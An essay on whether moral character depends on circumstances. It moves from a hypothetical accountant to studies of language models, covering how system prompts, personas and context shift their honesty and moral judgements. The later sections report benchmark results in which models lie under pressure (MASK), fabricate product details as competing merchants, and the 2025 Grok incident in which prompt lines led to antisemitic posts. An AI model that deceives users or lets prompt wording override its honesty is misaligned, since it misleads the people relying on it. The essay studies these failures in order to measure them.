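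Alfano and Skorburg's definition of embedded character doesn't depend on stereotype threat, but their example needs the effect to be large enough to keep the loop going from one exam to the next, and the evidence for that is now thin. The example is also about intellectual performance rather than a moral trait such as honesty or kindness. The doctors who accept small gifts from drug companies may be a better example. The companies' influence can continue for years, it bears on a moral duty to patients, and a single doctor can do little to change how the companies behave. But the studies found only a correlation between gifts and prescriptions, and doctors who already liked a company's drugs may have been more willing to accept its gifts.

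## Is character that depends on support real character?

Suppose an accountant called Ruth spends ten years at a scrupulous firm, where colleagues check one another's figures and clients who want flattering accounts go elsewhere. In that time she never signs a statement she thinks is misleading. Then she moves to a firm where managers record sales before making them, and within a year she is signing these figures along with everyone else.

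If Ruth was honest during those ten years, her friends were right to admire her, and she has since changed for the worse. But she may only have worked at an honest firm, in which case her friends were admiring the firm's practices.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Aristotelians have a good argument that character that depends on support isn't real character. They require an honest person to act from a firm state of character and for the right reason. Howell (2016), in *Extended Virtues and the Boundaries of Persons*, illustrates this with a woman called Cate, who isn't really honest if she tells the truth only when it will please the listener, or really generous if she feels a selfish pang every time she gives something away.

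An accountant should refuse to sign false figures because they would mislead the people who rely on them. If Ruth refused because a senior colleague would have thought less of her, she did what an honest person would do, but not out of honesty. Badhwar, reviewing Alfano's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes between acting *in accordance with* a virtue and acting *from* it. An Aristotelian would say that someone with factitious virtue does only the first, because wanting to live up to one's image isn't honesty.

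The distinction matters in practice because someone who wants colleagues' approval will keep honest accounts at one firm and false accounts at another, and Ruth may have had this motive all along.

Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, suggests a gentler explanation. She thinks of character as a person's whole set of motivations, including desires, beliefs about the world, and ultimate goals and values. In a virtuous person these support one another, which Kamtekar credits to practical reasoning. Ruth probably cared about truthful accounts, a good salary and the respect of her colleagues. At the old firm she could have all three, so she never had to decide which mattered most. On this view she did have a character, but she hadn't finished working out the order of her priorities.

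### What good conduct needs in the background

Defenders of supported character reply that nobody acts well without some help from circumstances. They can use an argument from Badhwar's *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, although she is defending a version of Aristotle's view. She discusses an experiment in which 80% of people helped a man who seemed injured to pick up his books, but only 15% did so near a loud lawnmower. Alfano argues that influences such as the noise give a person no reason to act, and so have no place in the Aristotelian explanation of good conduct.

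Badhwar asks why influences such as mood should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them. A woman in a good mood may more readily notice a man who needs help, or find it easier to stop, and still help him because he needs it. Her mood is then a background cause of her action, like daylight and good eyesight, and not her reason for it.

The same could be true of Ruth. If her old colleagues always asked to see the invoices, she would have noticed missing ones she might otherwise have overlooked. She could still have refused to sign because the figures were false.

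Badhwar adds that a kind woman must help often enough, and for other people's sake, when her mood is neutral or bad. This condition makes sense for influences on motivation, but it would be too strict for influences on perception, since we don't think less of a rescuer for needing daylight to see. Whether a support is compatible with real character depends on what it contributes. Colleagues who help Ruth see that a figure is false aid her perception, as daylight aids the rescuer's. But if their approval is her only reason to care whether the figure is false, she is relying on that approval instead of honesty.

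Many real cases probably fall between these. Ruth might care about the truth but lack the nerve to confront a client alone, just as some of Milgram's volunteers may have wanted to stop but did so only after an ally refused. Ruth would then be refusing for her own reason, but some of her courage to do so would come from other people.

On Badhwar's reading, Aristotle was also more forgiving than his phrase about a "firm and unchangeable" character suggests. He allowed that a virtuous man could commit fraud or adultery under great temptation and still be virtuous. He also thought that passion perverts the minds of rulers, "even when they are the best of men", and Badhwar takes this to mean that a virtuous person who stays in a corrupting situation can become vicious. So even an Aristotelian can believe that Ruth was honest and that a year at the new firm gradually made her dishonest. This would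 be much harder to believe if she had signed false figures in her first week.

### Can a virtue be partly outside a person?

Howell's view implies that Ruth's old colleagues may have been part of her honesty. He rejects what he calls "skindividualism", the assumption that everything underlying a person's virtues lies inside her skin. He compares supports to antidepressants that make a man much more compassionate. If the man forgets his pills on a trip, he will be an unpleasant companion, but Howell doesn't think this shows the man was never compassionate.

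Howell also imagines a room with a magnetic field that dulls the parts of the brain involved in emotion. People in it might hurt others for trivial reasons, and we would conclude that the room had disabled their virtues, not that they had none. He thinks Milgram's laboratory was similar, because it cut volunteers off from the people who normally help them behave well.

In *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology*, Merritt (2000) gives up Aristotle's model of virtue because people depend on social support. Howell keeps the model by counting that support as part of the person.

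Howell argues mainly that people have virtues, and that they can have them only if virtues extend beyond the body, so virtues must extend beyond the body. He admits that a sceptic could accept the second premise but argue that virtues don't extend beyond the body, so people have none. He prefers his own version because we are more committed to praising and blaming people for their characters than to any theory of where a person ends.

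But both versions assume that people have no internal virtues. Badhwar would deny this, since she thinks ordinary people can have real but imperfect ones. Skorburg (2018), in *Where are virtues?*, disputes the evidence for that assumption. Situations don't explain significantly more of the variation in people's behaviour than personality does, and nearly all psychologists now study how the two interact. Skorburg concludes that the problem Howell set out to solve doesn't exist.

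Howell also faces the objection from the mathematician's pencil, that depending on something doesn't make it part of you. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call the mistake of assuming it does the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. The philosopher Robert Rupert adds that if dependence explains everything we want to explain, we shouldn't claim anything more. We can say that Ruth's honesty depended heavily on her colleagues, and it isn't clear what we gain by adding that they were part of it. It is also hard to decide which supports would count as part of it. Her honesty may have depended on her professional exams and her firm's insurers too, and few people would call the insurers part of Ruth.

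Howell replies that the skin is no better as a boundary. We count a brain or a hormone as part of a person because of how it affects what she does and feels, and other people can affect her in similar ways. He then considers the difficult case of Jean, who drinks moderately because she thinks her partner disapproves of a third drink, when in fact he wishes she would loosen up. Her belief keeps her moderate regardless of his real opinion.

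Howell answers that a brain injury can also cut one part of the brain off from the rest, and that this doesn't show the part never belonged to the mind. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that one misunderstanding rules out extended virtues. But it doesn't show that Jean's partner is part of her character when she reads him correctly. A critic can say that even then his opinion affects her only through what she believes about it.

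Skorburg tries to avoid the fallacy by requiring continuous feedback, the test that he and Alfano applied to friendship. He points out that virtues consist of ways of thinking and feeling, and that philosophers have made serious arguments that both can extend beyond a person. For example, a baby and a parent respond to each other's faces and voices from moment to moment, and this exchange may be part of how the baby controls its emotions. Skorburg's conclusion is more cautious than Howell's. He accepts that virtues may be inside people, but he thinks philosophers need to argue for this rather than assume it, an assumption he calls *default internalism*.

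That is reasonable, but serious arguments for a view don't make it true, and Skorburg's examples are open to doubt. He imagines a police officer whose smart glasses pick out a bomber in a crowd and keep updating the display as the officer moves. Skorburg thinks the glasses could become part of the officer's courage, because they would be part of how he judges danger and feels fear. But better information doesn't make anyone braver. The officer's courage lies in what he does once he knows of the danger, and it might be most obvious if the glasses failed.

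Skorburg's example of a brother and sister works better. She gives up a concert ticket for him, his thank-you note pleases her, and he is glad that she is pleased. The feedback between them consists of feelings that are part of gratitude and generosity. Still, it is hard to believe that the brother would have been less grateful if the note had never arrived.

### Credit before the move, blame after it

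We can judge how much credit Ruth deserves without settling where her honesty was located. Tony Soprano, the television gangster, can seem compassionate at home with his wife and then goes out and murders people. Howell denies that she extends his character, partly because he can drop his compassion so easily. Howell compares good character to a solar-powered traffic light. A light that worked only at the equinox, or that failed on every cloudy day, would be a bad one. A good one can use sunlight from many angles and stores enough power to get through the night.

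By this comparison, Ruth was honest at the old firm if others, such as her husband or fellow professionals, could also have kept her honest, and if she could have stayed honest for a while without anyone's support. Her year at the new firm is evidence about both conditions. If she challenged the figures for eight months and gave in only after her last ally had resigned, her honesty could survive the loss of a good deal of support.

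Howell is inclined to give more credit to people whose virtue is less extended, even while everyone behaves well. A colleague who would have stayed honest anywhere therefore deserves more credit than Ruth, although for ten years nobody could have told them apart. Howell holds that a virtue belongs to the person who has it, even when colleagues help sustain it. It still seems fair to give Ruth's old colleagues some credit for her record.

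Blame is a harder case for Howell. He thinks people in the magnetic room have some excuse, because in a sense "they are not themselves". By that reasoning Ruth has an excuse too, since the move took away part of her. But he also thinks that bad company can extend a person's vices, and that the person herself is then vicious. If Ruth's new colleagues have already replaced the part she lost, losing it doesn't fully excuse her.

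Perhaps the answer changes with time. In her first weeks at the new firm, Ruth has lost her old supports and faces pressure from near-strangers, so one false figure is partly excusable. By the hundredth false figure, the firm's ways have become hers. This seems right, but it would seem just as right to someone who thought her old colleagues were never part of her.

Ruth's circumstances also affect how much we should blame her. Milgram's volunteers had to decide within an hour, while Ruth had months to think, knew the accounting rules and could have resigned. If she had a mortgage and no other job offer, resigning would have been harder, and we should blame her less. If she knew the firm's reputation and joined for the money, we can also blame her for joining.

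The feedback test is useful here for judging blame. A large firm shapes a newcomer far more than she shapes it. Once Ruth is teaching junior staff to record sales early, she is helping to corrupt them, and she deserves blame for that as well as for what she signed herself. In Alfano and Montmarquet's *Can People Be Virtuous?*, Montmarquet suggests that judgements of moral responsibility are more like an art form than a science, and Ruth's case gives that some support.

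If Ruth had chosen the scrupulous firm because she knew she was easily led, she would deserve credit for that too. Badhwar gives much the same advice as Doris about avoiding risky situations, but adds that people can also have someone restrain them, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. An Aristotelian can call taking such precautions a virtue, because it takes self-knowledge and Ruth would be doing it for the right reason, to avoid misleading people.

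Maintaining the supports takes effort too. Ruth might ask the bluntest person in the office to review her work, and thank him when he finds a mistake. But someone with only one job offer has little choice of colleagues, so finding good support depends partly on luck. Ruth also needs to be somewhat honest already to want honest company.

### When bad company keeps people bad

Bad company can make a person's conduct as consistent as good company can. Like her first firm, Ruth's second firm gives her clear expectations, settled routines and approval for doing what her colleagues do, so her moral consistency may be just as high there.

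This can happen even if nobody means any harm. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley described an experiment in which smoke came through a vent into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it. The students may have taken one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Ruth's new colleagues can give her the same impression by signing without comment.

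Alfano and Skorburg accept that a person's surroundings can become part of a bad character as well as a good one. This isn't a reason to reject their view, since the training by habit that Aristotle recommended also produces vices when the habits are bad. But it means that support alone can't make a person good. She also needs either her own standard for choosing between supports or the luck to be among good people.

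Ruth's simplest remedy is to resign and find better surroundings. That may save her honesty, but it doesn't help the investors the firm is deceiving, and it could make the firm worse. Two people who refused to continue were enough to stop most of Milgram's volunteers. When honest accountants resign, the remaining staff lose colleagues whose example might have led them to refuse too.

Reforming the institution helps people who would never go looking for better company. A regulator can require outside audits, make firms change their auditors every few years and protect employees who report fraud. An accountant who keeps accurate books for fear of an inspector isn't honest, as an Aristotelian will point out, but investors get accurate figures either way. Protecting whistleblowers also helps employees who already want to be honest, because they no longer have to risk their jobs. However, the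 people who write and enforce the rules may be in bad company themselves.

Bock (2025), in *Virtue ethics and situationism*, would rather develop virtues that sustain themselves. He objects that other defenders of virtue have made it psychologically plausible by weakening it until it is no longer exemplary. He defines virtue as "self-sustained proper deliberation" and thinks virtue ethics should aim to be therapeutic, drawing on the work of therapists and the later Stoics Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius. Ruth could keep a habit of careful deliberation when she moves between firms. When a manager tells her that everyone records sales early, she can stop and ask whether that makes the figures accurate.

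Badhwar cites experiments in which people who habitually judge behaviour as honest or dishonest could tell the two apart even when another task absorbed their attention. A similar habit might help Ruth spot a false figure on a busy afternoon, though she would still have to refuse to sign it.

The evidence from Milgram comes closer to supporting Badhwar's argument. In three versions of his experiment, with 120 volunteers in all, 17 stopped without an ally beside them by 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demanded to be let out. Badhwar thinks the most likely explanation is that they had virtues such as justice, courage and compassion. She may be right, but an hour's conduct, good or bad, is weak evidence of whether someone has such virtues.

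The Stoics didn't expect people to become good alone. Epictetus warned his students to be careful about the company they kept until their principles were firm, and Marcus Aurelius began his *Meditations* by listing what he had learned from his family, teachers and friends. Piñeros Glasscock (2025), in *To Benefit or Succeed*, finds a deep tension between the Stoics' belief that a virtuous person cultivates virtue in others and their belief that her own happiness, which they thought depended on her virtue, is entirely up to her. If good people can make others better, it is hard to see how anyone's virtue can be entirely up to them.

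Self-sustained virtue may therefore be most realistic as a temporary reserve, like the stored power in Howell's traffic light. Ruth would need only enough to keep her from signing until she found an ally or another job, not enough to last her whole career at a corrupt firm.

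## Does a system prompt keep a language model's moral conduct steady?

Ruth took months to adopt the habits of her second firm, but a company can change a language model's conduct in seconds by rewriting its system prompt, and reverse the change just as quickly. The effect of outside support is therefore easier to study in models than in people, because researchers can keep the same model and change only the words it receives.

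### How the words affect an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

*p*(next token | system prompt, conversation so far, answer so far)

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps, and the input to each one includes the system prompt. If a car dealer's prompt includes "do not lie about mileage", those words make a true figure more likely each time the model gives a number. If the dealer deletes the instruction, it has no effect on later conversations.

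Pretraining alone gives the words in a system prompt some influence, since a character described as honest in a story usually goes on to speak honestly. Post-training adds to this influence by rewarding answers that follow the system prompt, even when a user asks for something else, so the model learns to give the prompt priority. But this learned tendency can fail. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can act unpredictably when a system prompt conflicts with other instructions from the platform or the user.

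A system prompt resembles the friend in the earlier toy example whose expectations never change, in that its wording stays the same however badly the model behaves. But a friend like Ashley notices a lapse and speaks more firmly the next time, which a fixed text can't do. The model's bad answer also stays in the conversation as part of the input to its next answer.

### A rule, a request and an attribution

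A developer who wants honest answers can write a rule ("do not lie"), a request ("please be honest") or an attribution ("you are honest"). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in models, lists examples close to attributions, such as "You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful", and pairs each with an opposite, in this case an AI designed to be "fundamentally deceptive".

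The difference between an attribution and an instruction may matter less for models than for people. Alfano suggested that praise can be a command phrased as a description. This describes a system prompt rather well, though it was a weak defence of praising a banker. Post-training teaches a model that a developer who writes "You are a pirate" wants it to talk like a pirate. "You are honest" could work the same way, even if the model has nothing like a self-concept.

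### Do honesty prompts reduce lying?

Testing honesty requires a way to tell a lie from a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Whether models really have beliefs is disputed, so the researchers use a practical test. They first ask the model about a fact in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief and compare it with what the model said under pressure.

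Across 1,500 such cases, Grok 2 lied in 63%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the main models that Ren and colleagues compared was plainly honest in more than 46%. The answers that were neither honest nor lies were mostly evasions or cases where the model had no consistent belief. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time, which suggests that they were measuring more than ignorance.

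They then placed a request before the original system prompt, asking the model to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful". The honesty score rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. These are small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, so a model can raise it by evading the question. The request may therefore have produced more evasion as well as more honesty.

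The evidence since then is mixed. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested several methods at Anthropic on models that lie in a range of artificial settings. Prompts that encourage honesty were among the best methods, along with further training on general examples of not deceiving people. But a model trained to lie for an experiment may be easier or harder to correct than one that lies for other reasons. Marks and Nanda (2026) raise this problem and turn to models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes give true ones. The true answers indicate that these models have the knowledge and that training has taught them to suppress it.

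*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) gave prompts a harder test by having models act as competing merchants and describe their goods to buyers. The six honesty instructions it tested included a polite request, a strict order, an appeal to ethics and a checklist for verifying claims. When the merchants were under pressure to win, they made up product details 82 to 99% of the time without an honesty instruction and 43 to 93% of the time with one. When the pressure came from a rival, they did so 65 to 88% of the time without an instruction and 52 to 83% of the time with one.

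The only wording that made a substantial difference was a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation. Under the pressure to win, it reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. An appeal to ethics had much less effect. Pettit's bus driver also behaved well to protect her reputation, but this result doesn't show that a model cares what anyone thinks of it.

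Changing the model internally can have a larger effect than these prompts did. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers in 53.6% of MASK cases. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote raised that figure to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were smaller for questions about statistics than for well-known facts, so these methods didn't make the model equally honest across situations either. The prompt tests used a different model, which rules out a direct comparison of effect sizes.

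### The experiment nobody seems to have done

None of the six merchant instructions was described as an attribution, and the MASK prompt was a request. No known experiment compares "you are honest" with "you should be honest" in a model's prompt, the way Miller, Brickman and Bolen compared "you are tidy" with "you should be tidy" in classrooms.

The closest study, *Beyond Creed* (2026), tests training rather than prompts. It compares safety training written in terms of the model's identity with safety training that leaves identity out. On a set of 320 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate rose by 10.0 percentage points after the identity training and by 16.6 points after the training without it. This result does not support the idea that character language works better, but refusing a harmful request is different from telling the truth under pressure.

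The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give one model the MASK cases with a rule, a request, an attribution or a neutral sentence of the same length, using several versions of each so that the result didn't depend on a single phrase. They could also follow Kraut and attribute honesty to the model only after it had answered honestly, when the description is most plausible.

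In the classroom experiment, the children were still dropping less litter two weeks after the messages stopped, so something in them or their class had changed. A system prompt, however, does not change the model itself. If a developer removes a sentence from the prompt, any remaining effect has to come from text already in the conversation or from a separate memory that the developer has attached.

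### Playing a hundred characters

A prompt can also give a model a persona. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer each question in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas. The 30 questions are about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and each answer is a rating from 0 to 5.

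Costa and colleagues calculated two measures from these ratings. Let *μ*ₚ_q be a model's average rating when it plays persona *p* and answers question *q*, and let *σ*ₚ_q be the standard deviation of its ratings, which is their typical spread over repeated answers. *Moral robustness* is 1 divided by the average spread:

*R* = 1 ÷ (average of *σ*ₚ_q over all personas and questions)

*Moral susceptibility* is how much the average ratings differ from one persona to another. For each question, *τ*_q is the standard deviation of *μ*ₚ_q across the personas, and *S* is the average over the 30 questions:

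*S* = (*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*₃₀) ÷ 30

Suppose a model rates loyalty 5 every time it plays a soldier and 1 every time it plays a hermit. Its answers never vary within a persona, so its robustness is infinite. But each persona's average is 2 points from the midpoint, 3, so the model's susceptibility on that question is 2.

| Family | Models tested | Moral robustness (*R*) | Moral susceptibility (*S*) |
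|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92 to 108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10 to 28 | 0.81 to 1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10 to 14 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4 to 4.6 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3 to 4.1 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

The Claude models were about 30 times as robust as the Grok models, but the typical spread was small for both, at about 0.01 of a point on the scale for Claude and 0.3 for Grok. Changing the persona had a larger effect in every model. Averaged over the models, the importance of authority was 4.58 with one persona, 1.64 with another and 2.55 with none.

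This kind of robustness is much less demanding than Doris's, which has to hold in unfavourable circumstances. Costa and colleagues only repeat an identical question, so their measure is closer to what Doris called stability. Their measure also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises, and it becomes infinite at zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1.

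High susceptibility isn't necessarily a fault, because the models were doing what the researchers asked. Playing a murderer convincingly doesn't make an actor more violent. It would be a fault if a persona led a model to deceive its user, but a questionnaire can't show whether that happens. Answers can change without behavior changing, as when the "voter" questions changed people's answers but not their turnout.

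Costa and colleagues think robustness depends mainly on post-training, because a model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale) and size seems to make no difference. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) supports this view, since models trained to follow instructions described their own traits more steadily than pretrained models did. But a company's models usually share much of their pretraining too, so comparing families can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

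The claim that pretraining determines susceptibility has weaker support. Costa and colleagues found no clear pattern by model family, yet family accounted for 54% of the variation. Sorting 15 models into six families at random would account for about 36% on average, so 15 models are too few to tell whether family matters.

### What happened to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online (ARY News, 2025, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*).

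xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its findings. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

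The first of these lines attributes boldness rather than honesty to Grok, and the others are instructions. xAI particularly blamed the instruction about tone and context, which made Grok continue any hateful talk already in a thread, so its conduct depended on the person it was talking to. A model can therefore become less consistent by following its system prompt closely.

xAI said the lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". If three sentences could do that, those values were not robust in Doris's sense. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is hard to accept as a full explanation. A prompt can only make some of a model's possible responses more likely than others, and a differently trained model might have responded to the same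 lines by being rude without praising Hitler. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a part. In addition, xAI was investigating its own failure, and the "politically incorrect" instruction was in use at about the same time.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more careful test, in which the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's changes to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. Because the prompts didn't change everything Grok said, some of its leanings must have come from training.

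xAI repaired the damage with more prompting. A few days later, as Willison records, it told Grok 4 to "Trust your own knowledge and values" when people asked about its identity, and to answer from its own analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. These lines ask for something like the self-sufficient character that Aristotle wanted. Yet Grok needed xAI to supply them, and xAI could delete them the next day.

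### The same dilemma in different words

A user's wording, and not only the system prompt, can affect a model's moral judgement. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used four moral dilemmas and varied the remark that followed each one. In one dilemma, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three remarks that appealed to duty, three to consequences and three to virtue, and then asked, "Is this morally correct?"

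They put the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small models and used another model and human annotators to translate the answers into formal logic. They then checked for conflicts, comparing only answers to the same dilemma and the same type of appeal. Over the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. The paper emphasises the highest rate, 78%, which comes from the dementia dilemma with appeals to duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

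Even 18% may be too high. One remark about the dementia case says that lying violates a duty, and another says that telling the truth puts a rule above protecting a vulnerable person. "Is this morally correct?" therefore refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, and a perfectly consistent person would answer the two prompts differently.

Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. According to Llama's answers to both remarks, lying might be compassionate and the right choice depended on several considerations. One answer listed motives and consequences, and the other listed honesty, harm and long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two lists are not equivalent, but a thoughtful person might easily give both answers on the same day.

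A more convincing example involves a library manager who must choose between funding busy branches and small ones. After a remark about how much rural readers would gain, Llama called funding the small branches morally correct. After a warning that busy branches would be overwhelmed, it said that favouring them could be justified, although it still preferred a more equal approach. The remarks supplied different arguments, so some change was reasonable. To test whether wording alone changes a model's judgement, researchers would have to keep the act and the arguments the same. They would also have to repeat each prompt word for word, because a model may answer the same question differently by chance.

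### Directing conduct and steadying it

A system prompt can make a model more honest without making it more consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies in 10% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, where the pressure to lie is greater. A prompt that lowers both rates by ten percentage points, to 0% and 60%, leaves the gap between them unchanged. To make the model more consistent, the prompt would have to reduce lying more in the hard cases than in the easy ones.

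The merchant experiment is the best evidence on this point, and it suggests that most honesty prompts fail there. The New York Times test shows that prompts can direct a model's opinions quite strongly, and the persona experiment shows that they can direct its answers about morality. Some models then give almost the same answer each time the same prompt and question are repeated. So a system prompt can provide much of what Doris called stability, but there is little evidence that it provides consistency across situations.

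The stability a system prompt provides depends on the people who write it. According to The Decoder, Grok's output on 8 July 2025 described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By 11 July, with new instructions, its answers described that idea as "subjective fluff".

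## How does the setting of deployment change a model's conduct?

A company that writes a system prompt controls only part of what its model receives. Users add messages and documents, tools return results, and other models may send requests. A model's deployment context consists of its task, tools, users, other agents and the length of the interaction. A situationist would expect some of these factors to change the model's conduct even when they don't affect what is right.

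### A drunk man at the station

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave models a written equivalent of the noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, a neutral one untangling a hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one a drunk man at a station who smells of urine and grabs your sleeve. They then placed each text before an unrelated moral question.

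Their main set of questions had 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones. The model had to answer A or B, and Shaw and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each option. Where one option followed a moral rule and the other broke it, they calculated

*p*(follows the rule) ÷ [*p*(follows the rule) + *p*(breaks the rule)]

In the easy cases, the averages were as follows.

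| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The shifts of over 30% reported in the paper's abstract come from Llama, the smallest of the four models. But even neutral text lowered Llama's average by about 20 percentage points, so most of the fall came from adding any text at all. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, moved by only one point. The best evidence for situationism comes from Qwen, because pleasant and neutral texts made it slightly more likely to follow the rule, while unpleasant ones lowered its average by 12 points. Unpleasant images had little effect on either of the two models tested with them.

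Unpleasant text had mixed effects on how harshly models judged people. When Qwen judged 500 everyday actions, unpleasant text raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. Qwen also judged 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The probability that it blamed only the writer fell from 49% to 12% after unpleasant text, and to 22% after neutral text. Shaw and colleagues emphasise a much smaller change, a rise in verdicts that everyone was at fault, which fits better with the idea that a bad mood makes people disapprove of others.

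The added text may have changed the models' answers because the models were predicting what a person would do. The main questions described something that had happened to "you" and then asked "Which of the following would you do?" People in stories often behave worse on a bad day. When Qwen reasoned in writing before answering, it considered whether the user might be in a bad mood. This written reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama.

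Shaw and colleagues therefore recommend something like Harman's advice to avoid bars. A developer could have one step gather the facts of a case and pass only the relevant ones to the step that makes the decision. This is easier with a model than with a person, who can't choose to forget the drunk man she saw that morning. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and a good answer may need to take a user's distress into account.

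### A personality test after a divorce

In a test called PTCBENCH (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models filled in a standard personality questionnaire after reading that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just experienced one of six events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. The study collected 39,240 records. After GPT-4o-mini read that it had just divorced, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and its score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low, rose by 11.6.

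These changes provide little evidence about moral consistency. The researchers told the models to take their circumstances into account, so a model that described itself as miserable after a divorce was following instructions. The sizes of the changes are also uncertain. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, yet a summary table shows Claude changing the least of the four models.

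The software around a model can affect its conscientiousness score. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen, a framework that lets a model work as an agent, carrying out a task over several steps. The model's score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, but typically by only around two points without the framework. A company that tests only the model may therefore learn less than it expects about the product it builds with that model.

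Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for such differences inside two small models. For each of 30 conversation topics, they identified neurons, or small computing units, that were active more often when the model played one side of a trait, such as extraversion, than when it played the opposite. Within a single trait, the pattern of active neurons differed between some topics about as much as it differed between traits, while questions on the same topic produced similar patterns. This resembles Mischel's findings at the summer camp, where each child reacted to particular situations in his own consistent way.

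The resemblance may be partly superficial, because questions on the same topic share a lot of vocabulary and the researchers displayed the patterns with a method that finds whatever best separates the topics. The practical results were also modest. Wei and colleagues adjusted the neurons that suited each topic to make a model express the personality they wanted, and another model gave the results an average score of 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for the best rival methods that needed no further training.

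### What a long conversation does

A questionnaire can miss persona drift, a model's gradual departure from its usual or assigned persona during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures this drift using activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and points for similar kinds of behaviour tend to be close together.

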